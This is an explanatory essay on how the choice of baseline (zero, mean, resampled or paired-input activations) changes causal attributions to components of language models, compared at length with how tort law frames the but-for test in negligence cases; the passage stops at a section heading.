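# Choosing a counterfactual baseline when attributing model behaviour to internal components, with tort law as a comparison

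## What a causal attribution compares

Causal attribution means identifying which part of a system, or which event in a history, was responsible for an outcome. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks do this when they report that a particular part of a language model produced a particular answer. Courts do it when they decide whether a careless act injured someone. Both compare what happened with an imagined case in which the suspected cause was different. The *baseline* is whatever replaces the suspected cause in the imagined case, and someone has to choose it. The choice can change the conclusion, and researchers disagree about which baseline to use. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, has dealt with a version of this problem for more than a century.

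A toy network shows how the choice of baseline can change whether a part appears to cause an answer. Suppose the network answers "yes" whenever its parts' outputs add up to more than zero. On one input, part A outputs 4 and the other parts total −1, so the sum is 3 and the answer is "yes". If we replace A's 4 with 0, the sum falls to −1 and the answer flips to "no", so A appears to have caused the "yes". But suppose A outputs 4 on almost every input. Replacing its output with its average then leaves the sum at about 3 and the answer at "yes", so A appears irrelevant.

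Both calculations are correct. Setting A to zero tests whether the network needs A's output at all, while setting it to its average tests whether the network needs anything in that output specific to this input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, makes the same distinction, noting that zeroing a component removes both its average output and its variation around that average, while substituting the average removes only the variation.

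The outcome of a negligence case can depend on the same kind of choice. In *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol and Co Ltd*, which the House of Lords (then Britain's highest court) decided in 1962, a steel erector had fallen to his death from a tower. His employers had not provided a safety belt. Compared with a case in which they provided a belt and made sure he wore it, their failure caused his death. The judges imagined only that the employers had provided a belt. They inferred from the evidence that he would not have worn it, so the claim failed. They also held that the employers had no duty to urge him to wear one, which ruled out the more demanding comparison.

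*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives a notation for the comparison, in which v is the part of the network under study and y is the network's actual output. The 2026 paper writes y(v ← v′) for the output the network would have given if v had taken the value v′, with all other outside factors held fixed. The baseline is v′, and "the output without v" is undefined until someone chooses it.

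### How a network's parts add up

Real language models resemble the toy network more than one might expect. Most are transformers, an architecture that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, known as the residual stream. The list starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer then has two kinds of machinery: attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Neither overwrites the list. They read it, compute a new list of the same length, and add the result to what was there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, express the state after layer ℓ as a running sum:

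h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Here h(0) is the starting encoding, and every other term is what one layer's attention heads or MLP added. Each attention term is a sum over that layer's heads. After the last layer, a final step converts the total into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

Because each part adds its own term, a researcher can change one term directly without modifying the rest of the network. A *component* is a part that a researcher can alter separately in this way, such as an attention head, a neuron inside an MLP, or a direction in the space of possible lists. Its *activation* is the numerical output it produces on a given input. Unlike in the toy network, later components take the running sum as input, so changing an early term also changes what they compute, and subtracting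 one number usually doesn't give the final effect.

*Ablation* means replacing a component's activation with a baseline value, letting the rest of the network run, and measuring how the output changes. The baseline can be zero, the average, or another value; *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists five options in current use. *Activation patching* uses the same component's activation on another input as the replacement. The researcher runs the network on the second input and stores the activation, then runs it on the first input with the stored activation inserted, and compares the result with an ordinary run on the first input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) calls this swap an "interchange intervention".

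Before choosing a baseline, a researcher has to make sure the ablation replaces the right thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of zeroing a single head, both of which look reasonable in code. One zeroed numbers after the layer had mixed its heads' outputs together, so it removed a little of every head's output. The other zeroed the head's output before the mixing. On a copying task, the effects that the two methods assigned to the heads were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

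### The name-completion task

Arguments about baselines need a behaviour simple enough to score. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard one. It studies how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues an unfinished sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that the sentence has not repeated. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI) or, more plainly, the name-completion task.

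A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*. Wang and colleagues subtract the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one to get the *logit difference*. A difference of zero means that the model gives the two names equal probability, and each further unit multiplies the odds in favour of the right name by about 2.7. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

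When performance is this close to perfect, accuracy would miss a good deal. An ablation could cut the logit difference from 3.56 to 1 and the model would still choose "Mary". *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* warns that near the ceiling, accuracy can hide changes in confidence that leave the predicted token the same. The logit difference is also unaffected by how much probability goes to words other than the two names. This matters because many other words could follow "gave a drink to", so GPT-2 small gave the right name a probability of only 49% on average.

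Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a *circuit* of 26 attention heads, a circuit being a subset of components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. Their experiments raised the same problem as the toy network. They rejected zero as an arbitrary baseline, because later components may rely on a component's average output as a fixed offset, and used averages instead. They then had to choose which sentences to average over. Every sentence in the task repeats one name. If a head signals this repetition, it does so in every sentence, so its average over task sentences still contains the signal, and replacing the head's output with that average would not remove it. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

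The task is still in use four years later, partly because earlier work has already identified which attention heads do what. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the published circuit as an independent test of its account of ablation. The test uses two versions of each sentence, with the names swapped.

### The but-for test

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than the law requires, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. A defendant who plainly behaved badly can still win if the claimant fails to prove causation. CALI's *Negligence*, an American casebook, divides causation into cause in fact, which is whether the conduct produced the injury, and proximate cause, which is whether the law should limit liability even if it did. Only cause in fact has much in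 common with what an ablation measures.

The usual test for factual causation is the *but-for test*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as the counterfactual question of whether the victim would have suffered the same harm had the defendant not acted as he did. The casebook's version is to remove the unreasonable conduct from the facts and see whether the harm goes away. But when the defendant failed to act, there is no conduct to remove. According to CLIC's *Factual causation*, a public guide to Hong Kong law, the question is then what would have happened if the defendant had complied with the duty.

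The claimant must prove the answer on the balance of probabilities, that is, as more likely than not. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips accepted that under this standard some defendants will pay for harm they did not cause, and others who did cause harm will escape liability. He also quoted a Scottish judge, Lord Prosser, on how strange it looks to a scientist that a court treats the probable as proved. A medical expert who found something marginally probable would take that as a reason to keep investigating.

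A simple example is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, which the English High Court decided in 1968. Three nightwatchmen began vomiting after drinking tea and went to a hospital's casualty department. A nurse telephoned the doctor on duty, who did not see them and told her to send them home. One of the men died of arsenic poisoning, and his widow sued.

Mrs Barnett won on duty and breach. The duty is still good law, and the UK Supreme Court relied on *Barnett* for it in 2018, in a passage that Thomas (2018) reproduces in *Supreme Court rules that hospital receptionist owes a duty of care*. She lost on causation because the judge was satisfied that her husband would still have died, five hours after admission, if the hospital had admitted him. According to PolyU's teaching summary, *Barnett v Chelsea & Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, there was little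 or no chance that he would have received the antidote in time. In *Implications of Tort Law decisions*, a lecture he gave as President of the UK Supreme Court, Neuberger (2017) uses the case to illustrate the orthodox rule before turning to later decisions that relaxed it.

In Barnett, the judge compared what happened with what a hospital working at an ordinary pace would have done, which was to examine the man, admit him and treat him too late. If the judge had instead imagined a doctor meeting the man at the door with the antidote, the same telephone call might have counted as a cause of death. The judge did not use that comparison because the law did not require that much of the hospital.

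A researcher can rerun a network on the same input with one activation changed and observe the result, whereas the judge had to infer from medical evidence what would have happened with a better doctor. For a single run, the researcher therefore doesn't need to decide the outcome on the balance of probabilities, and the law's techniques for weighing doubtful evidence are of limited use. The law's rules for specifying the imagined case are much more interesting, because researchers still dispute which rerun to perform.

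### Whether, how much and what share

"This caused that" can answer three separate questions, and both courts and researchers run into trouble when they slide from one to another.

One question a causal attribution can answer is whether something was a cause at all. Barnett concerns only this question. The corresponding finding for a component is that ablating it changes the model's answer or moves the score by more than a stated threshold.

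A causal attribution can also measure how large an effect was. Even after finding that negligence killed someone, a court may have to estimate how long the person would otherwise have lived, and Lord Phillips notes in Sienkiewicz that it will draw on population statistics as well as facts about the deceased. In the name-completion task, the size of a component's effect is how far the logit difference falls.

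The remaining question is how much of the credit or blame each cause should get. Some industrial diseases grow worse with every exposure. Lord Phillips explains that when several exposures have contributed to such a disease, courts hold each defendant liable only for its own part, though the division may have to be "rough and ready". Researchers face a similar task when they want to divide a model's score among its components. They can't always use each component's effect as its share, because shares must add up to the whole score and effects need not. Suppose the logit difference is 3 and ablating either of two heads alone reduces it to 0. Each head has an effect of 3, so the effects total 6, twice the logit difference.

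*FlyHack* (2026) offers some evidence that the baseline matters more for measuring the size of a component's effect than for identifying which components are important. It studies a network modelled on the fly's visual system, and compares quick estimates of each connection's importance with the results of replacing connections one at a time. It treats replacement by zero, by an average and by a value from a contrasting input as "distinct causal questions". The quick methods ranked the important connections highly under all three, but the effect sizes they gave were meaningful only for the kind of replacement they were built around. A fly-vision model is very different from a language model, so the result may not carry over. If it does, a researcher who only wants a shortlist of components can be somewhat less careful about the baseline than one who reports an effect size.

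People act on these answers. Barez and colleagues survey work that uses an understanding of a model's internals to edit its knowledge, steer its behaviour and monitor it. When such work relies on a claim that a component matters for a behaviour, a poor baseline can misdirect it. Part A of the toy network, which produced 4 whatever the question, easily passed the zero test. An engineer who trusted that test and wanted to know why the network answered "yes" to this input would study A, which carries no information about the input. A monitor attached to A would always show the same reading. A poor baseline can also make researchers overlook a component that matters. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over the task's own sentences, they might have dismissed a head that supplies something the task depends on.

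A sensible baseline does not guarantee control over a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm by experiment that it causes a behaviour, and still be unable to control that behaviour reliably by intervening on the mechanism.

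## What tort law puts in place of the wrongful act

In *Barnett*, the judge compared what the hospital did with ordinary competent care. Every court that applies the but-for test has to choose a comparison like this, and the usual wording of the test leaves the choice open. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an act is a factual cause if "in the absence of the act, the outcome would not have occurred". When a speeding driver hits someone, the absence of the act could mean that he kept to the speed limit or that he never got into the car.

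Robertson's *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* removes most of this ambiguity by dividing the test into steps. The court identifies the injury the claimant is suing over and the conduct the claimant alleges was negligent. It then imagines a case in which the defendant's conduct differs only enough to be non-negligent, "changing nothing else". Finally, it asks whether the claimant would probably have escaped the injury in that case.

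### The driver and the excess speed

Suppose a driver is doing 40 mph where the limit is 30. A pedestrian steps into the road 20 metres ahead. The driver brakes, but the car needs 36 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 33 mph and breaks his leg. From 30 mph the car would have needed 23 metres, so it would still have hit him, at about 14 mph. Suppose also that the doctors agree this would have broken his leg too.

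Under Robertson's steps, we remove only the driver's extra 10 mph. The pedestrian's leg still breaks at the lower speed, so the speeding did not cause the injury and the pedestrian's claim fails on causation. If we instead removed the driver entirely, the pedestrian would cross safely, and we would conclude that the driver caused the broken leg.

A careful driver who hits someone is also a but-for cause of the collision, because it would not have happened without him. Imagining the driver away therefore cannot show whether carelessness made any difference. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, express the legal requirement as causation by the "wrongful aspect" of the defendant's conduct. Here, driving along the road was lawful, and only the excess speed was wrongful. Zeroing part A of the toy network had a similar weakness to imagining the driver away.

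The other steps can also decide a case. Suppose the pedestrian also suffered a head injury that a 14 mph collision would not have produced. The speeding then caused the head injury but not the broken leg, and a court that identified the injury only as "being hit by a car" would miss the difference.

"Changing nothing else" can be hard to apply because a driver's speed also affects where the car is. If the driver had kept to 30 mph since leaving home, he would have been further back when the pedestrian stepped out, and the pedestrian would have crossed safely. By that reasoning, speeding an hour earlier could be a cause of a collision that happened at a lawful speed. The comparison is useful only if the car is already approaching the pedestrian and only its speed differs.

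When the court imagines the defendant acting properly, it keeps the claimant's own habits the same too. Robertson gives the example of a man who hurts himself by misusing a product and sues the manufacturer for failing to warn him. If he admits that he would not have read any warning, the judge will probably rule against him without sending the question to a jury. The claim in *McWilliams*, the case of the missing safety belt, failed for the same reason.

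Wright and Puppe point out that this involves a fiction. For the driver to have been going 30 mph, something earlier would have had to be different. Perhaps he was less late, or more cautious by temperament, and those differences would have had other effects. They ask how fast he would have been going, or whether he would "instead have been playing golf". Courts reverse only the condition in dispute and ignore what would have had to change earlier to reverse it.

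Wright and Puppe compare this practice with the work of the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed causation by asking what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours. Lewis stipulated that a world with a small, local violation of the laws of nature, or "miracle", is closer to ours than a world with a different past. A researcher who ablates a component performs the kind of miracle that courts have to imagine, by overwriting a single activation and leaving the earlier computation unchanged. The objection that the imagined situation could not have arisen by ordinary means therefore applies to ablation as well.

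### Whether anything must fill the gap

The analysis so far has replaced the wrongful speed with a lawful one. In a 1961 article for the Cambridge Law Journal, the legal scholar Glanville Williams objected to replacing the wrong with anything. *Loss Counterfactuals* (Teng, 2026) quotes his view that subtracting the supposed cause "must not be accompanied by the invention of any other imaginary facts". Williams held this view no matter how likely it was that the replacement would have occurred. He thought that substitution led to obviously untrue conclusions.

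A simple case supports him. Suppose a builder carelessly reverses a lorry through a garden wall one morning, and the owner had hired him to demolish the same wall that afternoon. If we replace the careless reversing with what would have happened otherwise, the wall is rubble by evening in both cases. We then seem forced to conclude that the lorry did not bring down the wall, even though it did. Under Williams's rule, we subtract the reversing and add nothing. We leave out the afternoon's demolition because it never took place, so the wall stands in the comparison and the lorry is the cause.

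Teng replies that this result is fine if we ask what the owner lost. The builder still behaved carelessly, but the owner is no worse off by evening than he would have been anyway. That seems right as an account of loss, which is Teng's subject, but it does not answer Williams on what knocked the wall down. The two writers are partly addressing different questions, and a comparison that gives a sensible figure for compensation can give a silly answer about what caused an event.

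Teng's other replies are more damaging to elimination. Teng argues that it is impossible, because a person who does not catch the train to London must be doing something else. Teng also argues that supporters of elimination do not really practise it. Asked to eliminate negligent speeding, they would picture the same driver on the same road at a lawful speed, which is a conservative substitution.

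The speeding example shows this, because a car on a road has to have some speed. If we subtract the whole 40 mph and add nothing, the car is stationary and the pedestrian walks past it. Elimination in this strict sense makes speed a cause of every collision, whatever the limit. (Zero ablation, the nearest counterpart of elimination in a network, likewise replaces the component with a definite number.) To subtract only the excess, we must already have a lawful speed in mind. Omissions like the one in *Barnett* are harder still for Williams, because there is no act to subtract.

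Elimination works best when the wrong is a separate event added to a situation that was stable without it. If someone throws a brick through a window, we can remove the throw and leave the window intact without knowing what the thrower would have done instead. We are still assuming something in place of the throw, such as the brick staying on the ground, but every plausible replacement gives the same result, so nobody needs to argue about which one to use. The replacement does matter in Teng's own example of negligent financial advice. If the client was considering several investments, we cannot tell how much the bad advice cost without asking where the money would have gone instead.

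Teng is therefore right that something must take the place of the wrongful act. He treats the conservative substitute, the same drive at a lawful speed, as at most a presumption, an assumption that stands until someone disproves it. He thinks a speeding driver should be able to prove that he would have taken a short flight if he had not sped.

Suppose the driver who broke the pedestrian's leg would otherwise have flown. Without the car, the pedestrian would have been unhurt, so the speeding counts as a cause of the broken leg. If a driver who dislikes flying had done exactly the same thing, the speeding would not count as a cause. Teng would admit such evidence because a comparison closer to what would really have happened is truer, and because fixed assumptions systematically favour one side. That is a reasonable argument about compensation, which aims to restore the claimant's position,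 but a much weaker one about whether the extra 10 mph broke a leg. Imagining the flight removes the whole journey, including the lawful part, which brings back the comparison that proved too much. Williams's suspicion of invented facts seems justified here, even though his remedy does not work.

### When several lawful acts were open

When a driver was speeding, the court can replace the wrongful act with a fairly obvious alternative, driving at the speed limit. The choice is less obvious for many other duties, because the defendant could have complied in several ways, only some of which would have prevented the harm. *Robbins v London Borough of Bexley* (2013), decided by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, is a particularly awkward example.

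Mrs Robbins owned a house in Kent that backed onto a park. The council had a row of poplars in the park, a little over 30 metres from the house, and their roots drew moisture from the clay under her foundations. The house suffered damage in the dry summers of 2003 and 2006. The council had known since early 1998 that the trees could cause such damage, and the trial judge found that it should have started pruning them regularly.

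Accepted practice at the time was to cut back the crown (the leafy part of the tree) by about 25% of branch length every three or four years. Research published in 2004 found that this did not reduce soil drying. A tree had to lose 70–90% of its crown volume to dry the soil less, and even then the benefit lasted two years at most. So the house would still have cracked even if the council had done everything the law required of it from 1998.

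The council had done nothing, but it argued that the least it could lawfully have done would not have helped, and that this should decide the case. In its view, its negligence had made no difference, so paying Mrs Robbins would give her a windfall.

The judge had looked instead at what the council would actually have done. The council issued works orders for a 25% reduction in 2004 and 2005, but nobody carried them out in time. When contractors arrived in September 2006, they removed every shoot that bore leaves. A 2005 survey recorded that the trees had been "very heavily topped" in the past. The judge inferred that any earlier pruning would have been just as severe, and therefore effective. The Court of Appeal upheld his award of about £150,000.

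The result for the 2003 damage depended even more on the imagined case. On a three-year cycle, the council would have pruned in 1998 and 2001, and the effect of the second cut would have worn off by the summer of 2003. On a four-year cycle, it would have pruned in 1998 and 2002, in time to protect the house. The judge relied on a policy document that the council had written in 2006 to find that it would probably have chosen four years.

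Lord Justice Vos, who gave the leading judgment, rejected the council's argument because it misdescribed the duty, which was to take reasonable steps to prevent damage. Pruning by 25% was one such step, and building a concrete wall to block the roots was another. Since the law did not prescribe a particular step, the judge had to ask which one the council would have taken. Lord Justice Moore-Bick found the council's argument attractive, but held that the supposed windfall only reflected what the breach of duty had cost Mrs Robbins.

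Both judges relied on *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, in which a doctor negligently failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, who then suffered brain damage that a tube in his airway would have prevented. The House of Lords held that the claim could succeed either if the doctor would in fact have inserted a tube had she come, or if it would have been negligent for her not to. So a doctor who would have done more than the law required could be liable for staying away, even though one who would have done only the minimum would not be.

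The council preferred *Beary v Pall Mall Investments*, a 2005 case about a financial adviser who failed to tell a client that he could buy an annuity (a contract that pays a regular income). The client would not have bought one just because he heard it was an option, but he argued that the adviser, after mentioning annuities, would have gone on to recommend one. The court refused to consider this argument because the adviser's duty was to mention annuities, so what he would have done was the same as what he should have done.

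These cases are hard to distinguish. In each, the defendant failed to do something that might have led to a more useful step the law did not require. Vos thought the difference lay in how specific the duty was. If so, much depends on how a court chooses to word the duty. If the Court of Appeal had described Bexley's duty as pruning by 25%, the same trees and evidence would have produced the opposite result.

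### The legal minimum, or the likely choice

Contract law has the kind of rule the council wanted. When a contract allows several ways of performing it, courts assess damages as if the party in breach would have done the least the contract allowed. Teng cites a judge's example of a lease that the landlord can end after 7, 14 or 21 years. If the landlord wrongfully ends it after 5, the tenant recovers damages for only 2 more years, even if the landlord would probably have let the lease run for 10.

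The rule is meant to avoid making people pay for more than they promised, but it can lead to a counterfactual that nobody believes. Teng describes a seller who must deliver 10, 20 or 30 kilograms of apples, has already paid to have all of them packed in 20-kilogram crates, and then delivers nothing. Without the breach, the buyer would plainly have received 20 kilograms, yet the rule assumes 10. Delivering 10 wouldn't even have been easiest for the seller, who would have had to break open a crate.

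Michael Pratt, a legal scholar whose work Teng quotes and disputes, argues that a court must use a legal principle to choose among the lawful paths the defendant could have taken. Because the defendant in fact broke his duty, Pratt argues, no evidence about the actual world can settle which of those paths he would have taken otherwise. The court has to pick one, and without a principle its choice will be arbitrary.

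Teng answers that courts never have certainty and do not need it. They regularly decide what two people said in an unrecorded conversation when the two disagree and there were no other witnesses. Deciding what a council would have done with its trees is not obviously harder when there are records of what it did in other years.

This answers most of Pratt's objection. A court's task is also easier than Pratt suggests because it need not identify the single path that the defendant would have taken. Suppose the defendant had three lawful options and would have chosen them with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. None of them is more likely than not, but if the first two would both have prevented the harm, the claimant would have had a 70% chance of escaping it, which is enough. But the court cannot treat the options as equally likely just because each was lawful. The council in *Robbins* took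 a similar approach when it argued that only a minority of the non-negligent programmes would have prevented the 2003 damage. The court was more interested in which programme the council would have adopted.

Pratt's argument is still strong when there is no evidence of what the defendant would have done. Bexley had pruned its trees before and pruned them again later, but a court may have no such evidence about a defendant with no record of taking the precaution. It then needs a default. Teng accepts the legal minimum as that default because he thinks people generally act in their own interests. He and Pratt therefore disagree mainly about whether good evidence against the default should override it.

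### The smallest correction

Another possible principle is to start from what actually happened and change as little as possible. Lord Leggatt set it out in the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), writing that the court should change the defendant's conduct "to the minimum extent necessary to achieve compliance with the duty". His example is a motorist who hits a pedestrian while driving at 40 mph in a 30 mph zone. The comparison is with the same motorist driving at 30 mph. Leggatt dismisses other possibilities, such as the motorist staying at home, taking another route or stopping on the way, as "not of interest".

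He adds that motorists must also drive at a speed that is safe in the conditions, which on a particular day might have been 25 mph. If the claimant relies on that duty, 25 mph is the right comparison. This reverses the verdict in the example of the broken leg, because a car doing 25 mph would have stopped in about 17 metres, short of the pedestrian. Driving too fast for the conditions therefore caused the injury, even though exceeding the speed limit did not.

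This "minimum change" is often, but not always, the same as the legal minimum. Suppose the speeding driver had much better brakes than the law requires. The smallest correction lowers his speed and leaves the brakes alone. An imagined driver who took only the legally required care in every respect would have had worse brakes, and might have hit someone the real driver would have missed at 30 mph. Robertson's instruction to change nothing else favours keeping the good brakes.

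*Rukhadze*, which was not a negligence case, shows how much can depend on how the wrong is identified. The defendants had worked for a business that was negotiating to recover a dead Georgian businessman's assets for his family. They resigned, took the opportunity for themselves and made net profits of $179 million. The trial judge ordered them to hand over about $134 million, after an allowance for their work. They appealed, arguing that they should not have to surrender what they would have earned without breaching any duty.

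The trial judge had found that if the parties had carried on without a breach, they would most likely have agreed to give the defendants half the profits, so the wrongdoing would account for only the other half. Leggatt refused to use that comparison. The defendants were free to resign, so the smallest correction leaves their resignation in place and removes only their taking of the opportunity. They then earn nothing from the work, so the wrongdoing accounts for all of the profits. The defendants also pointed to the disloyal steps they had taken before resigning. If those steps were the wrong, the smallest correction would have them resign first and then win the contract with the same profits, so the wrongdoing would account for none of them. Leggatt answered that the main wrong was taking the opportunity, and that exactly when they set about it was "a sideshow".

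A court therefore cannot use a principle of minimum change to identify the wrong. The principle only limits how far the court can depart from the facts once it has identified the wrong. It also has limited legal authority, because Leggatt was in the minority on this reasoning. Lord Briggs, writing for four of the seven justices, held that the but-for test does not apply to profits of this kind. But as an account of ordinary negligence, Leggatt's method closely matches Robertson's.

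Teng would treat minimum change, like the legal minimum, as a presumption that evidence can displace, because otherwise a court might ignore what would really have happened. *Robbins* seems to support him, since the smallest lawful programme would not have saved the house. But we could also read the facts another way, although the court did not, by correcting only the council's failure to get the pruning done and leaving everyone else's habits as they were. The council would then order a 25% reduction, as it did in 2004 and 2005, and the contractors would cut off far more, as they did in 2006. The trees would still lose their crowns, even though the correction is small. Similarly, in *Bolitho* we correct only the doctor's failure to attend, and what she would have done at the bedside is a question of fact.

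On this reading, the court makes the minimum change to the conduct, and the duty determines which aspect it alters and how far. The court then uses evidence to decide what would have happened after that change, such as how far a car would have travelled before stopping, whether contractors would have followed their instructions, or whether a customer would have read a label. The parties can dispute what would have happened without reopening the question of what to alter.

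Tort law takes the replacement for the wrongful act from the duty that was breached. If a driver was going 40 mph where the speed limit was 30, the court can replace 40 with 30. An attention head has no duty to output anything in particular, so researchers need some other justification for the replacement value they choose.

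## What researchers put in place of a component's activation

Unlike in tort law, no duty determines the replacement value, so researchers have to decide what question they are asking and choose a value that suits it. Common choices are zero, an average, the component's activation on another input, and a constant fitted for the purpose.

A hypothetical model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One component's activation is 6 on enthusiastic reviews and 4 on lukewarm ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The model's margin for "positive" over "negative" is that activation minus 3. The margin is therefore 3 on an enthusiastic review and 1 on a lukewarm one, so the model calls both positive.

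Suppose we ablate the component on an enthusiastic review. If we replace its activation of 6 with zero, the margin falls by 6, from 3 to −3, and the model calls the review negative. The margin falls by 1 if we instead use the component's average activation, 5, and by 2 if we use its activation on a lukewarm review, 4.

The drop of 6 measures the component's whole contribution to the margin, most of which it would make for any review. The drop of 1 measures how much this review's activation adds beyond the average. The drop of 2 measures how much the component contributes to the difference between an enthusiastic review and a lukewarm one. An engineer who wants to delete the component needs the drop of 6, while a researcher who wants to know how the model tells the two kinds of review apart needs the drop of 2.

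In the table below, A(x) is the component's activation on input x, and E means an average over a reference set of inputs X.

| Method | Replacement for A(x) | Information about x that remains | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None | Does the model need any output from this component? |
| Mean | E[A(X)] | None | Does it matter how this activation differs from the average? |
| Resample | A(x′), with x′ drawn at random | None | What happens if the activation comes from an unrelated input? |
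| Added noise | A(x) + random noise | Some, depending on the amount of noise | How much disturbance can the behaviour survive? |
| Paired input | A(π(x)), where π(x) is a partner chosen for x | Whatever x and its partner share | Does the component carry the difference between x and its partner? |
| Mean over paired inputs | E[A(π(X))] | None, if one average serves every input | Does the component carry what generally separates these inputs from their partners? |
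| Optimal | The constant a* that does least damage | None | How well could the model do without this component's information about x? |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation *total* if the replacement is statistically independent of the input and *partial* otherwise. Adding a little noise is a partial ablation, because an activation of 6 stays close to 6 and so still carries information about the input. Even a total ablation removes this information only from the ablated component, and other components may still carry it.

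Averages can leak information. Researchers often compute a separate average for each position in the sentence, but sentences differ in length. Only the longest sentence reaches the last position, so the "average" there is that sentence's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all the positions beyond the length of the shortest sentence. In the name-completion study, Wang and colleagues kept some information on purpose. They averaged within each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. Their replacement therefore preserves the sentence's grammar but not its names.

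### When zero is a natural value

One advantage of zero ablation is that it matches a change an engineer could make to the model. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so setting a head's output to zero has the same effect as removing the head. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) use this equivalence to shrink models in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. If zeroing a head does no harm, they delete its weights. If replacing its output with the average does no harm, they delete the weights and add a fixed vector instead. Zero ablation also requires no reference data, so researchers don't have to justify which inputs to average over.

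García-Carrasco and colleagues tried both methods on GPT-2 small to get a smaller model that could still complete three-letter acronyms. Working backwards from the last layer, they ablated each component and permanently deleted it if the output barely changed. With averages, they cut the model's size by 33%, leaving only two attention heads and all the MLPs, and it still got every test item right. With zeros, they could cut only about 20% before accuracy collapsed, and they concluded that zero ablation might be "too aggressive". The later layers apparently relied on the deleted heads' average outputs, even though the task did not require what those heads computed about the particular acronym.

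*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream on every input, an extreme version of the toy network's part A. To avoid mistaking such a head for an informative one, the study replaced the outputs of the first-layer heads with their averages in a small transformer trained on number sequences. The model's mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that those heads' outputs hardly depended on the input.

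Attention heads are especially poor candidates for zeroing. A head's output is based on a weighted average of what it reads from the tokens available to it, and the weights add up to 1, so it cannot give every token zero weight. Li and Janson note that when no token gives a strong signal, heads may read from a padding token at the start of the text. A head with nothing relevant to pass on therefore still adds an output to the residual stream, and there is no reason to expect that output to be zero.

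Zero makes more sense for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero on any given input. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used one with 32,768 features to study how GPT-2 small handles film reviews. About 1,400 features helped a simple classifier recognise sentiment, but only 116 of those were active on at least 5% of the reviews. To ablate a feature, Xie and Al-Moubayed set it to zero and converted the list back into an ordinary activation, so ablating an inactive feature changed nothing.

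For a feature like this, zero is the usual value, and it means that whatever the feature detects is absent. Later layers routinely receive activations without the feature, so zeroing it when it is active is a sensible way to test what the model would have done if it had been off. This argument doesn't apply to a feature that is active on almost every input, because zero is then as unusual for it as for an attention head.

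The right value can also depend on the type of network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that setting parts of image classifiers to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average, the opposite of the usual pattern. This may be because many image networks turn negative numbers into zeros, so zero is a common activation.

Developers can make zero a natural value by training a network with dropout, which sets random activations to zero. The network learns to treat zero as a sign of missing information. But Li and Janson point out that this changes the network under study. It also encourages the network to spread the same computation over many parts, which makes it harder to tell what each part does.

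### Which inputs to average over

Mean ablation correctly leaves the output of Nanda's head unchanged, because the average of a constant 100 is 100. It isolates the part of a component's effect that varies with the input, which is usually what researchers want to know. The choice between zero and the mean sometimes matters little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar losses in mathematical performance whether it set five heads to zero or to their averages.

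The average, however, depends on the reference set. If nine in ten film reviews are enthusiastic, the component's average is 5.8 instead of 5, and mean ablation lowers the margin on an enthusiastic review by only 0.2. If we average over enthusiastic reviews alone, the average is 6 and the margin on those reviews doesn't drop at all. The component then looks irrelevant, although it alone makes the margin higher on enthusiastic reviews than on lukewarm ones.

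The mean over paired inputs fixes this. We pair each enthusiastic review with a lukewarm one, average the component's activation over the lukewarm reviews, and get 4. The drop is 2, the same as for a direct swap. Wang and colleagues used this method when they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over many partners also reduces the effect of chance wording in any one of them. But someone has to design the partners, and the result depends on the design.

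An average may also be a value that the component never produces. Our component outputs 6 or 4, but never their average, 5. This is harmless while the margin rises and falls with the activation. But suppose a later component computes the activation's distance from 5. That distance is 1 for both kinds of review, so the later component cannot help to tell them apart. Mean ablation reduces the distance to 0, which changes the later component's output on every review. Mean ablation would then attribute a large effect to the original component, even though the model does not use the information it carries.

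### Swapping in a partner

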